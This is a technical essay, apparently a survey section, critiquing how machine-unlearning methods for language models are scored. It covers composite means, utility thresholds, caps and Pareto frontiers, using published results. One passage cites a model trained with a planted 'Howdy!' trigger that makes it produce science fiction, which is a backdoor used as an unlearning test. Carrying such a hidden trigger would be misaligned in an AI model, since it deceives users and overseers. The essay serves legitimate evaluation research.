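The retrained model's score in the second ranking looks wrong. The model has 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for utility, and the harmonic mean of those is 0.47, but the table lists 0.58. The harmonic mean of all three of its scores is 0.58 within rounding, so that figure was probably carried over from the first ranking.

The difference matters because the retrained model is the standard for correct forgetting. Its score of 0.47 ranks it behind six of the eight methods, while 0.58 would rank it behind four. GD scores 0.87, nearly twice as high as the retrained model. The methods are meant to approximate retraining, so a score that ranks six of them above the retrained model does not measure how close they come to it.

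GD reaches 0.97 by over-forgetting. The retrained model's forgetting score is low partly because it has learned what an answer about an author usually looks like. To score 0.97, a model has to give the correct answers far less probability than a model never trained on them would.

Making the removed text too unpredictable to the model is a fault for privacy. Suppose a hospital removes one patient's notes from a model. To a model that never saw them, the notes would be about as predictable as any other patient's. After heavy gradient ascent, they may be far less predictable than comparable notes, so anyone who can read the model's probabilities can tell that someone tried to remove them. This reveals that the hospital held a record on the patient. Dorna and colleagues conclude that a developer needs to detect when the model has returned to its default behaviour and stop unlearning at that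 point.

Including privacy in the harmonic mean puts the retrained model back on top, with 0.58 to SimNPO's 0.53. But the composite score still increases with forgetting beyond the retrained model's 0.31, so a method could outrank the retrained model, though none of the eight does. For example, a hypothetical model with 0.50 for forgetting, 0.90 for privacy and 0.99 for utility would rank above it with a score of 0.73, despite forgetting more and having a lower privacy score. Under the lowest-score rule, RMU and SimNPO already beat the retrained model.

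### Scores that stop at the target or peak there

A forgetting score can take the target into account by levelling off once a model reaches it. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does this for each forgetting measure m, with

progress = |m(unlearned) − m(original)| / |m(retrained) − m(original)|

and a cap at 1. If the original model scores 0.90 on some measure of memorisation and the retrained model 0.40, an unlearned model at 0.65 has made half the progress, and any model at 0.40 or below gets full marks. Because of the absolute values, a model that moved the wrong way, to 1.00, would get 0.2 instead of 0. The cap also hides over-forgetting, so the paper reports a separate privacy measure whose ideal value is zero and which turns positive when a model has forgotten too much.

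A stricter score falls again beyond the target. If f\* is the retrained model's forgetting score, one simple version is

peaked score = the smaller of f / f\* and (1 − f) / (1 − f\*)

This is 0 for a model that has forgotten nothing, 1 at the target, and 0 again at f = 1. The following table applies both ideas to the models of Dorna and colleagues, with f\* = 0.31, and takes the harmonic mean with utility, leaving out privacy. The last two columns and the retrained model's 0.47 are again calculated from the published scores.

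| Model | More forgetting always better | Capped at 0.31 | Peaked at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| AltPO | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| SimNPO | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Retrained model | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| IdkNLL | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

GD falls from first among the eight methods to fifth with the cap and last with the peak. With the cap, only utility separates the scores of methods that have forgotten enough, so GD's utility of 0.79 lowers its rank but its over-forgetting does not. With the peak, GD loses nearly all of its score for over-forgetting. SimNPO rises from sixth to first with either the cap or the peak, and the privacy axis doesn't contribute to that rise.

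The slopes of the peaked score are also a choice. Here a model loses about 3.2 points for each point of forgetting short of the target and about 1.4 for each point past it. Someone who considers over-forgetting worse than under-forgetting would want a steeper slope past the target.

A more serious weakness is that a model can match the retrained model on average without behaving like it. SimNPO scores 0.32, almost exactly on target, but its privacy score is only 0.63, so membership inference attacks can still distinguish the two models. An average of 0.31 could also come from a model that has lost all knowledge of some authors and kept its knowledge of others intact. Even when a retrained model exists, someone has to choose which outputs to compare and how to measure the distance between them, and a model that matches on one measure may differ on another. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) is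 therefore too quick to describe evaluation as trivial in this case on the grounds that one can measure that distance.

### When the target is ignorance

The case against over-forgetting is much weaker for hazardous knowledge. A developer who removes knowledge of pathogens wants the model to be useless to someone building a weapon. Patient privacy is not a reason to make the model resemble one that never read the material, and in practice no such retrained model exists. Being unusually bad at questions about enhancing a virus does little harm as long as the model can still help with ordinary biology. Any damage to that ability should be measured on the utility axis.

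For multiple-choice questions, the natural target is chance accuracy. In the earlier WMDP example, the original accuracy was 65% and chance was 25%. For an unlearned accuracy x, the smaller of (0.65 − x)/0.40 and x/0.25 gives a score that peaks at chance. An accuracy of 35% scores 0.75, 25% scores 1, and 10% scores 0.40. Atil and colleagues' correction cuts values off at 0 and 1. If they apply the cut-off to hazardous questions as they do to MMLU, 10% and 25% both score 1, which overrates the model at 10%.

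Free-text answers have no such floor, so researchers have to decide what complete forgetting means. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), the forgetting score is the fraction by which unlearning lowers a judge's worst-case score for the model's answers on the forget set. It reaches 1 only if the judge's score falls to zero. The overall score is the forgetting score minus the fractional loss on the retain set.

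Suppose a retrained model could still get 30% of the original judge score by guessing, and lost no performance on the retain set. Its overall score would be 0.70. A model that answered every question about the subject with nonsense and lost a fifth of its retain-set performance would score 0.80. The retrained model should rank higher when the target is a deleted biography. When the questions come from a weapons developer, I would not object to ranking the nonsense model first on forgetting alone, though losing a fifth of retain-set performance is a serious drawback.

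A good forgetting score doesn't show that the knowledge is hard to recover. When Dorna and colleagues trained unlearned models on the forget set again, many regained the facts faster than the retrained model learned them. Anyone who wants forgetting beyond the target as a safety margin against recovery therefore needs evidence from actual recovery attempts.

### Ten methods for models that also see images

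*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of comparison to models that take both images and text. It tested ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark, with 10% of the data marked for forgetting. Six of the methods are general, and four are specific to models of this kind. Of these four, MIP-Editor and MANU edit or prune selected neurons, MMUnlearner restricts which weights the forgetting step may change, and SMFA trains a small add-on to the model.

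The paper's overall score is the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness. Robustness covers changes to the model (such as retraining it on related data), manipulated prompts and images, and membership inference attacks. The last column, the harmonic mean of the same three scores, is not in the paper.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Published mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
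| GD | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.612 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Retrained model | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.632 | 0.592 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.585 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 | 0.569 |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
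| Untouched model | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| KL | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.617 | 0.566 |
| GA | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.171 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 | 0.318 |

GD and MIP-Editor tie for first place on the published mean. Under the harmonic mean, MIP-Editor stays first among the methods, while GD drops to fifth because its utility is lower. MANU rises from seventh to third, and GA and SMFA swap places at the bottom. MIP-Editor dominates RMU, MANU and KL, so its lead over them doesn't depend on the formula.

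The ranks of the reference models are a bigger problem than the tie. The untouched model outranks three of the ten methods, and three methods outrank the retrained model. The GA model has lost almost all its abilities, yet it scores only 0.048 below the untouched model. One reason is that GA has the highest robustness score of all, because most attempts to extract an answer fail on a model that can barely answer anything. Chen and colleagues point this out themselves.

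Another reason is that the forgetting score barely separates the untouched model from the retrained one, at 0.687 and 0.696. The score averages five parts, and the untouched model does better on all of them except the probability of the correct answer, where the retrained model leads as expected. GD's gain over the untouched model is about ten times the gap between these two models, so its lead on this axis is little evidence of whether it has forgotten the right amount.

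The averaging also makes some serious failures nearly invisible. For each membership inference attack, Chen and colleagues use a score that peaks at chance:

1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training example above an unseen one. GD scores 0.000 on an attack that uses the model's gradients, so the attack separates the two groups almost perfectly. But this attack is one of five in one of three parts of robustness, which is one of three parts of the overall score, so failing it completely lowers the overall score by at most 1/45, or 0.022.

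Chance may also be the wrong target. The retrained model scores only 0.456 on the same attack, equivalent to an AUC of 0.77 or 0.23, although it never trained on the forgotten examples. The two groups of examples probably differ in some way unrelated to training. Dorna and colleagues avoid using chance as the target by measuring how close each attack result is to the retrained model's.

Chen and colleagues state that the rankings depend on the aggregation rule and that their mean lets a strength on one axis offset a weakness on another. They intend the overall score to be read alongside its components, and they argue for considering the axes together because doing well on one does not guarantee the best combined result. They chose each method's settings by the mean of forgetting and utility on the same test data that they report, so they warn that the scores may be optimistic and treat small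 differences as descriptive only. This warning applies to most of the ranking, including the order of the top three, because eight of the ten methods lie within 0.030 of each other.

### Stable rankings under one formula

Some changes to an experiment have little effect on rankings. *K-Bench* (2026) tests the removal of personal information from models that act as agents. Its score multiplies three factors: how well the method suppresses leaks, how much retained knowledge survives, and whether the agent still works. Six methods, three base models and three random seeds gave 54 results. The choice of method accounted for 64% of the variation in the score, and how the researchers put the personal information into the model accounted for 0.1%.

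The ranking of the methods depended somewhat on the base model. Rank correlations between pairs of base models ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. With six methods, a correlation of 0.94 means that two neighbours swapped places, while 0.77 would result if, for example, the first and third methods swapped.

This stability is good evidence that the methods really differ on that score, but not that the score weighs the three factors correctly. A formula that undervalues retained knowledge will do so on every base model and can produce the same questionable winner each time. Because a product lets a method offset damage on one factor with gains on another, *K-Bench* also ranks the methods a second way. It lists methods that damage retained knowledge or the agent too much separately, under the factor they failed, and ranks the rest only by how well they suppress leaks.

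## Comparing forgetting at a fixed level of utility

A utility threshold sets a limit on lost utility instead of a price for it. Someone chooses a share τ of the original model's performance, discards every model that retains less, and compares the rest on forgetting alone. A method with several models competes with the best one that passes:

F(τ) = the highest forgetting score f among the method's models with u ≥ τ

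Method A beats method B at τ if A has the higher F(τ). Lowering τ can only add eligible models, so F(τ) either rises or stays the same.

The choice of the utility threshold τ can matter as much as the choice of a composite formula. Applying the rule to the forgetting and utility scores that Dorna and colleagues published for eight methods gives four different winners, depending on τ.

| Threshold τ | Winner | Its forgetting | Its utility |
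|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99, up to 1.00 | SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Above 0.95, up to 0.99 | NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Above 0.79, up to 0.95 | AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.79 or lower | GD | 0.97 | 0.79 |

These are the four undominated models from the earlier comparison. If τ equals the utility of an undominated model, that model wins, because any model with at least as much utility and more forgetting would dominate it. A threshold can therefore select any undominated model, whereas a weighted average can never select some of the balanced ones. A dominated model can at best tie on forgetting, and it then loses the tie-break because it has less utility.

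With a utility threshold, even the smallest gain in forgetting outweighs any loss of utility that keeps the model at or above the limit, but no gain in forgetting can make up for falling below it. With τ = 0.90, a model that scores 0.61 for forgetting and 0.90 for utility ranks above one that scores 0.60 and 0.99.

### The case for a threshold

The best argument for a threshold is that people who deploy models often know how much damage they can accept but not how much utility they would trade for more forgetting. A company with a customer-service assistant may already require every new version to answer at least 95% as many test questions correctly as the current one. It can use that requirement as the threshold, and it has no reason to know how many correct answers a point of forgetting is worth.

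Using a utility threshold also avoids most of the problems with scales. Among the models that meet the threshold, only the order of their forgetting scores matters, so any rescaling that preserves the order gives the same ranking. A p-value of 10⁻⁴ ranks above one of 10⁻¹², and nobody has to convert the difference into points of utility. A model whose utility has been ruined can't rank first, however much it has forgotten, because it fails the threshold.

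This argument is weaker for a research paper than for a company, because a company sets a limit for its own tasks, while researchers have to choose one limit on a public benchmark for readers with different needs. Limits are also rarely exact in practice. A company that accepts a 5% loss of utility would probably still find a model with a 5.1% loss usable.

A utility threshold doesn't penalize over-forgetting either. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, the retrained model easily passes a threshold of τ = 0.90, but it ranks behind AltPO, IdkDPO, NPO and SimNPO because its forgetting score is 0.31. Someone who wants to match the retrained model still needs a forgetting score that stops rising at the target or peaks there.

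### Unlearning with Control

Two methods rarely produce models with the same utility. Wang and colleagues presented a way to adjust the models after unlearning, called Unlearning with Control, at the ICLR conference in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Run the unlearning method as usual, which turns the original weights θ₀ into new weights θ.
2. Mix the two sets of weights: θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the original model and at α = 1 the unlearned one.
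3. Find the largest α at which the mixed model keeps more than a share τ of the original model's extraction strength on retained data.
4. Compare the mixed models' extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for Phi-1.5. They measure retention on 400 questions that the unlearning runs did not use. The next table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on two TOFU splits. PO is their name for plain training on "I don't know" replies.

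| Method | Retain score, 5% split | Forget-set score, 5% split | Retain score, 10% split | Forget-set score, 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.774 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| GA | 0.778 | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| GD | 0.743 | 0.339 | 0.777 | 0.098 |
| KL | 0.721 | 0.095 | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.721 | 0.110 | 0.777 | 0.370 |
| PO | 0.772 | 0.550 | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| RMU | 0.711 | 0.403 | 0.787 | 0.753 |

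On the 10% split, NPO looked better before mixing because KL had kept only a third of the original retain score. After mixing, both have a retain score of about 0.78, and KL leaves less knowledge of the forget set in the model (0.279, against 0.370 for NPO). Much of KL's damage to utility came from how far the training had gone, and mixing undid more of that damage than of the forgetting.

GD leads this split by a wide margin, but only on the original wording of the questions and answers. On TOFU's paraphrased versions, the forget-set scores of GD, KL and NPO are nearly equal, at 0.120, 0.124 and 0.124. Users are unlikely to phrase a question exactly as it appears in the training data, so the paraphrased scores may be more useful.

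The retain scores also vary more than intended. On the 10% split they range from 0.70 to 0.79 (85% to 95% of the original). With τ = 0.90 the floor is about 0.745, and GA falls below it. On the 5% split, four of the six methods fall below the floor, including the two leaders, KL and NPO. Only GA and PO meet the requirement, so PO would win under a strict reading of the rule, with a forget-set score of 0.550.

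The search for α probably explains these misses. Wang and colleagues use a binary search, which continues in the upper half of the range if the mixed model passes at the midpoint and in the lower half if it fails. The published procedure returns the last α tried, even if the model failed there. Returning the largest α that passed would solve this. KL and NPO would then forget somewhat less on the 5% split, but the published results don't show how much.

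The ranking on that split also depends on the weight λ of the retain term. For each method, Wang and colleagues recommend one value for all splits: 2 for GD, 10 for KL and 20 for NPO. In their tuning results, a GD run with λ = 4 scores 0.090 on the 5% forget set and 0.749 on retained data, which meets the floor and beats both leaders. If each method is represented by its best tuning run that meets the floor, GD scores 0.090, NPO 0.102 and KL 0.349, reversing the published order.

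That reversed order isn't reliable either. It is based on the best of many runs, selected using the same data on which the results are reported, and neighbouring settings give very different results. GD's forget-set score is 0.436, 0.339, 0.090, 0.209 and 0.453 at λ = 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10. With jumps of this size, a single run per setting isn't enough to establish which of the three methods is best on the 5% split.

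### Is the mixed model still the method's model?

The mixed model was not itself trained, so its score may not reflect the unlearning method. But it is a usable model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could also mix weights in practice, since this can preserve the model's overall performance even after plain gradient ascent. For developers who plan to do this, the mixed models are the right ones to compare.

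Someone using a method as published would normally recover utility by unlearning more gently. Gentler training may produce different weights, which may forget more or less than the mixed model at the same utility. Wang and colleagues prefer mixing because training results are so sensitive to settings that even intensive tuning often misses the desired utility. Each new setting also requires another training run, while a new α requires only another evaluation.

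Mixing two models' weights doesn't necessarily mix their behaviour. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a · b · x. With weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1) it outputs x, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), it outputs 0 for every input. An unlearned language model starts from the original's weights, so a case this extreme is less likely. Wang and colleagues plotted the scores of four methods on two models and found that the scores changed smoothly with α and mostly in one direction. This supports using a binary search, but it doesn't show that gentler training would give the same results as mixing weights.

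Their own experiments suggest that shorter training can give better results. On the 5% split, they stopped KL after two passes through the data instead of five and then mixed as before. The forget-set score fell from 0.095 to 0.023 and the retain score rose from 0.721 to 0.793, so the shorter run dominates the longer one. If mixing could fully make up for training that went too far, the two runs should have ended with similar scores.

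Before mixing, RMU scored 0.00 on both the forget set and the retained data on every split, so unlearning had ruined the model. On the 10% split, mixing restored 95% of the original retain score, but also 91% of the original forget-set score. RMU followed by mixing therefore did badly with these settings, but a gentler RMU run might have done much better.

### Pass marks, caps and forgetting thresholds

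Many papers apply a threshold without adjusting the models first. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests a form of gradient ascent that pushes hardest on the words the model still predicts with confidence. To pass on WMDP, a model must achieve more than 80% of the forgetting that RMU achieves with access to retain data, and it must lose no more than 15% of its utility, measured by MMLU accuracy. The published pass and fail results fit a loss of 15% relative to the original accuracy, not 15 percentage points.

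The original Zephyr-7B model answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, and RMU reduced this to 31.9%, so the forgetting threshold is an accuracy of about 38.3%. The original model's MMLU accuracy was 58.1%, so the utility floor is 49.4%. Among the methods that used only the forget set, only CALIBURN met both thresholds, with 28.4% on biology and 51.4% on MMLU.

That result depends heavily on the 15% allowance. SimNPO forgot slightly more, with 27.1% on biology, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 47.4%, a relative loss of 18.5%. With an allowance of 20%, SimNPO would have passed and ranked first on forgetting. At 10%, CALIBURN would have failed too, because it lost 11.6%, and no method without additional data would have met both thresholds.

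Yang and colleagues also report a composite score, the drop in WMDP biology accuracy minus the drop in MMLU accuracy. CALIBURN scores 28.6 and SimNPO 25.9, so CALIBURN's advantage doesn't depend only on the thresholds. But adding a composite to a threshold reintroduces an exchange rate between utility and forgetting, here one percentage point of MMLU for one of WMDP.

When the forgetting mark is set relative to another method, whether a method passes also depends on that other method's result. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy started at 44.0% and RMU reduced it to 26.9%, so the mark is about 30.3%. SatImp, another variant of gradient ascent, passed with 29.8%. If RMU had reached 26.0%, the mark would have been 29.6% and SatImp would have failed with the same accuracy.

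*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap on perplexity as its utility threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 on the retained answers means that the model gives the correct next tokens a geometric average probability of one in ten. The paper's method, GraphSU, unlearns the examples in a deletion request along with related training examples that could reveal the same facts. The paper measures remaining knowledge by soft leakage, the share of test prompts that draw out an answer close in meaning to the forgotten one.

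Among models with a perplexity of 10 or less, GraphSU has the lowest leakage in all three of the paper's TOFU experiments with GPT-2 Medium. The experiments test removing whole answers, everything about an entity, and parts of answers. Without the perplexity limit, GraphSU leaks more on whole answers than GRU, a method that adjusts the forgetting updates to reduce damage to retained data. GRU leaks on 38.1% of prompts and GraphSU on 46.8%, but GRU's perplexity is 79.1, compared with 3.3 for GraphSU.

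Excluding that GRU model is reasonable, since it predicts retained answers very badly. But the comparison contains only one GRU model for this task, so it doesn't show how much a gentler GRU run would leak at a perplexity below 10.

Khan and colleagues say that the cap is a practical guardrail and not a universal cut-off, and they check other values. GraphSU has the lowest leakage under every cap from 5 to 50, which rules out the suspicion that they picked 10 to exclude a competitor. However, a cap just below that range would change the result. In the experiment on entities, GraphSU's perplexity is 4.94, so a strict cap of 4.9 would exclude it, although few people would reject it over such a small difference. The best remaining method would leak on 96% of prompts, compared with GraphSU's 55%.

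A fixed cap can also be far too loose for another model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, every method's perplexity is below 2, so a cap of 10 excludes nothing and the methods are compared on forgetting alone. For whole answers, GraphSU leaks on 13% of prompts and every other method on at least 90%. But GraphSU has the highest perplexity, 1.96, while the others range from 1.05 to 1.30, so a cap of 1.5 would have excluded it. A limit relative to the original model, like the one in Unlearning with Control, would adapt better to models of different quality.

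A model can also pass the cap despite serious damage. In one test, Khan and colleagues used a small local model instead of GPT-4.1 to extract the facts that GraphSU needs. GraphSU's perplexity rose from 4.30 to 9.95, just inside the cap. Its F1 score on retained questions, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, fell from 73% to 30%. They acknowledge the loss of utility. An F1 threshold set at even half the original value would have excluded the model, so the choice of utility measure can matter more than the exact cut-off.

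### A threshold on forgetting

The limit can also be set on forgetting instead of utility. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) counts forgetting as successful on TOFU if forget quality, the p-value from the comparison with the retrained model, is above 0.1, and then looks at how much utility the model retains. This order makes sense when the developer has to meet a forgetting standard, for instance because a court has ordered a deletion, and wants to lose as little utility as possible.

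A p-value is a poor choice for such a limit because passing is easier when the test has fewer examples. In Lizzo and Heck's comparison of seven methods on Llama 3, only UNLEARN passes, with a p-value of 0.257 and a utility of 0.605. It removes directions in the model's weights that they associate with the target. FLAT, which trains on pairs of unwanted and preferred answers, retains slightly more utility (0.610) but fails with a p-value of 0.084.

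By the large-sample formula for 400 questions, FLAT's largest gap from the retrained model is about 0.089, and the pass mark corresponds to a gap of about 0.087. With the 200 questions of the 5% split, FLAT's gap would give a p-value of about 0.41 and pass easily. UNLEARN matches the retrained model better, with a gap of about 0.072. The difference between the two methods is modest, but UNLEARN passes and FLAT fails because the pass mark falls between their gaps. FLAT also has higher utility and narrowly fails on the two other models that Lizzo and Heck tested.

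In their main experiment, they used UNLEARN on Llama 3 to unlearn English data. The model then passed when asked about the same facts in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed when asked in Hindi script. A developer who had tested only in English would have considered the request fulfilled.

### When the winner changes with the threshold

Comparing methods at a single utility threshold can miss differences between them, as two hypothetical methods, A and B, illustrate. The table lists three models for each method, with the forgetting score at each level of retained utility.

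| Retained utility | A's forgetting | B's forgetting | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |

A forgets more at the two stricter thresholds, and B forgets more at the third. A paper that used only τ = 0.90 could correctly report that A forgets five points more, but its readers would not learn that lowering the threshold to 0.80 raises B's forgetting by another 35 points and A's by only 10. B is the better choice for someone who can accept losing a fifth of the model's utility.

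Between these levels, the outcome depends on which models are available. With τ = 0.85 and only these six models, each method is represented by its model at a utility of 0.90, and A wins with a forgetting score of 0.60 to B's 0.55. Suppose each method also had a model halfway between its last two. Both new models would have a utility of 0.85, and B would win by 0.725 to 0.65. If the curves are straight between the known points, they cross at a utility of 0.88, which a comparison with few models per method can miss.

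In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, the ranking of the methods changes with the threshold τ, although they concluded that it stays the same at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. GA beats NPO on the forget set at τ = 0.4 and 0.6, with scores of 0.122 against 0.189 and 0.158 against 0.281 (lower is better). At τ = 0.9, GA comes last of the six methods with 0.701, and NPO comes second with 0.116.

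Part of GA's lead at the looser thresholds comes from NPO keeping more utility than required. At τ = 0.6, the minimum retain score is about 0.50. NPO's model scored 0.64 and GA's scored 0.47, slightly below the minimum. Because utility above the minimum doesn't count towards the ranking, a method that stays well above it can rank below one that drops close to it. On Phi-1.5, GA ranks first and NPO fourth at all three thresholds, so the reversal doesn't occur on every model.

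### Near misses and measurement error

A hard cut-off can turn a tiny difference in utility into a large difference in the result. Suppose B's most forgetful model has a measured utility of 0.795 instead of 0.80. With τ = 0.80 it no longer qualifies, and B is scored on its model with utility 0.90 instead. B's forgetting score falls from 0.90 to 0.55, and A wins with 0.70.

Differences of this size can be due to chance. CALIBURN's test on the Harry Potter books has a utility floor of 51.4% on MMLU. SimNPO passes with 51.8%, and WGA, another variant of gradient ascent, fails with 50.4%. WGA has the better composite score, 27.9 against 24.2, and the better knowledge score for the books, 2.1 against 6.9 (lower is better). MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.4 percentage points. SimNPO is only about one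 standard error above the floor. WGA is more than two standard errors below it, so its failure is less likely to be due to the choice of questions. Repeating the training with a different random seed could shift either result further.

Chance affects scores more when the test is smaller. Wang and colleagues measure retention on 400 questions. If each question is scored between 0 and 1 and the average is near 0.745, the standard error can be as high as 0.022. KL and NPO missed the floor on the 5% split by 0.024, which is only slightly more. GD's retain score for this split at τ = 0.9 is below the floor in the main comparison (0.743) and above it in the comparison of thresholds (0.751).

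Tuning makes this problem worse because each run is another chance to pass by luck. If a method's true utility is one standard error below the threshold, each run has a 16% chance of a measured score above it. With nine runs and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 79%. The method then enters the comparison with a model that doesn't meet the threshold, and methods with more runs benefit more often.

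Researchers can reduce this risk by using one set of utility questions to choose the run and another to check that it meets the threshold. They can also require a model to clear the threshold by a margin, such as two standard errors. The margin protects a deployer who cannot accept more damage, but it also excludes some models that meet the threshold, especially when the test is small.

Any single utility threshold is arbitrary, so it helps to report several. If a method wins at 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the result is useful to readers with any of these tolerances. A narrow failure at one level also matters less when others are reported. If the winner changes between levels, readers can use the result for the level that matches their own limit. Researchers should fix the levels before they see the results, because a range chosen afterwards can be made to end just before a level with an unfavourable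 result.

Testing several thresholds is most informative when each method can supply a different model for each one. Khan and colleagues vary the threshold from 5 to 50 but keep the same models, so only the set of qualifying models changes. Wang and colleagues choose a new α for every τ, so a method can use a larger allowance to forget more, although all its mixed models still come from the same training run. Either design should report the measured utility next to every forgetting score so that readers can see which models barely passed and which passed by a wide margin.

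## Trade-off curves and Pareto frontiers

A trade-off curve shows the highest retained utility that a method reached in testing at each level of forgetting. Many papers call this curve a Pareto frontier, but they also use that term for two other things, so a claim about one may not hold for the others.

### Three things called a frontier

To find a single method's trade-off curve, researchers train the method with many settings and keep the operating points that no other run of the same method dominates. Even a bad method has such a curve.

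The Pareto frontier of a comparison contains the undominated points among all the models tested, regardless of method. A poor method may have no points on the frontier, and adding a new method can remove existing points from it.

The true Pareto frontier is the set of best combinations of forgetting and utility that any method could reach, including methods not yet invented. Nobody knows where it lies, and test results can only show that it is at least as far out as the best models tested so far.

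An unlearning method can trade forgetting for utility and still do worse than another method on both. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, write that "Any unlearning method, therefore, lies on a Pareto frontier", because better forgetting typically reduces utility and higher utility typically reduces forgetting. That describes only how a method moves along its own curve. Their results table prints in grey the entries that are not Pareto-optimal, and there would be none if the claim held for the whole comparison.

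The paper's method, RASLIK, searches the training data for examples to forget and examples to retain. Liu and colleagues compare it with other ways of choosing examples, using two models, two datasets and two unlearning algorithms. They report that RASLIK is undominated in all eight combinations, and their numbers support this. However, random selection is also undominated in five of the eight.

In one of those five, the model had learned to reply with science fiction whenever an instruction began with "Howdy!". After it underwent unlearning with randomly chosen examples, a classifier still gave its replies an average probability of 96% of being science fiction. The model had barely unlearned the behavior, but it was undominated because it kept the most utility. A place on the frontier is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

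Khan and colleagues use the term more carefully, listing the undominated points among all the results they report. Their list for removing whole answers still includes the badly damaged GRU model and a model trained by direct preference optimisation that leaks on 99.9% of prompts.

*ShadowBench* (2026) describes a search for "the Pareto-optimal checkpoint" of each method, over five learning rates and up to three passes through the data. This search can easily leave several undominated checkpoints, so choosing one takes another rule. The paper disqualified checkpoints with a perplexity above 100. That cutoff can keep dominated checkpoints and exclude undominated ones, so "selected checkpoint" would be a more accurate name.

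### Why a training path need not be a frontier

A training path, like those Maini and colleagues plotted for TOFU, shows every model in the order training produced it. If the path reverses direction, as GD's did there, it can include models that are worse on both axes than an earlier or later one.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with its own method, JensUn. The model's accuracy on the forget set reached 0% after 100 training steps, but by then its accuracy on the retain set had fallen. Retain accuracy returned to its original level at around step 175. The model at step 175 dominates the one at step 100, so only the later one belongs on a trade-off curve.

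Training can also continue for too long. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used KL-regularised ascent to remove facts about Isaac Newton. After five passes, the model said it didn't know when Newton was born but still gave the right answer for Aristotle, whom the retain documents covered. After ten passes, it answered both questions by repeating the word "Christmas". The last five passes destroyed the model's utility with little or no further forgetting.

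A path also covers only one choice of settings, and a run with a different retain weight might dominate all of it. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is also not equivalent to a shorter run. Singh and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first tenth of training and then lower it gradually, so a checkpoint from halfway has missed the final low-learning-rate steps that a run planned for half the length would have had.

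Adding checkpoints to a sweep can still be useful, since a developer could stop at any of them. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) measures three models after each of 20 passes, with several values of a trade-off weight. It plots forgetting and utility in separate panels, so a reader who wants a trade-off curve has to match the points across panels.

### From a sweep to a curve

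Drawing a trade-off curve takes four steps:

1. Choose the settings to vary, such as the learning rate and the retain weight, and the range for each.
2. Train a model for each combination and measure its forgetting score f and retained utility u on the same tests.
3. Discard every run that another run of the same method dominates.
4. For each level of forgetting φ, draw U(φ) = the highest u among the remaining runs with f ≥ φ.

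The last step uses f ≥ φ because a model that forgets more than required also meets the requirement. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) defines its frontiers in the same way. The resulting frontier is a staircase that stays level or drops as φ rises. It contains the same information as F(τ), the best forgetting score at each utility threshold τ, but with the axes swapped.

The choice of settings matters because some settings hardly affect forgetting. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) first train a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence it. To handle a deletion request, they return to this model and train it further on only the retained data. They tried five privacy budgets between 0.5 and 100, where a lower budget means stronger protection.

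The version that adds noise to the training updates gave nearly identical results on Phi-1.5 at all five budgets, so the sweep produced roughly one point. Changing the budget for the version that replaces revealing words in the training text affected forget quality considerably but the final model's utility very little. If utility were exactly constant, only the run with the best forget quality would remain on the curve.

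The useful range of settings also differs between methods. Chew and colleagues tested nine methods and found that, without separate tuning, many configurations reduced accuracy on targeted and retained concepts to about the same level. When they tuned each method separately, the strongest ones did far better. A search grid that suits one method can therefore miss good settings for another.

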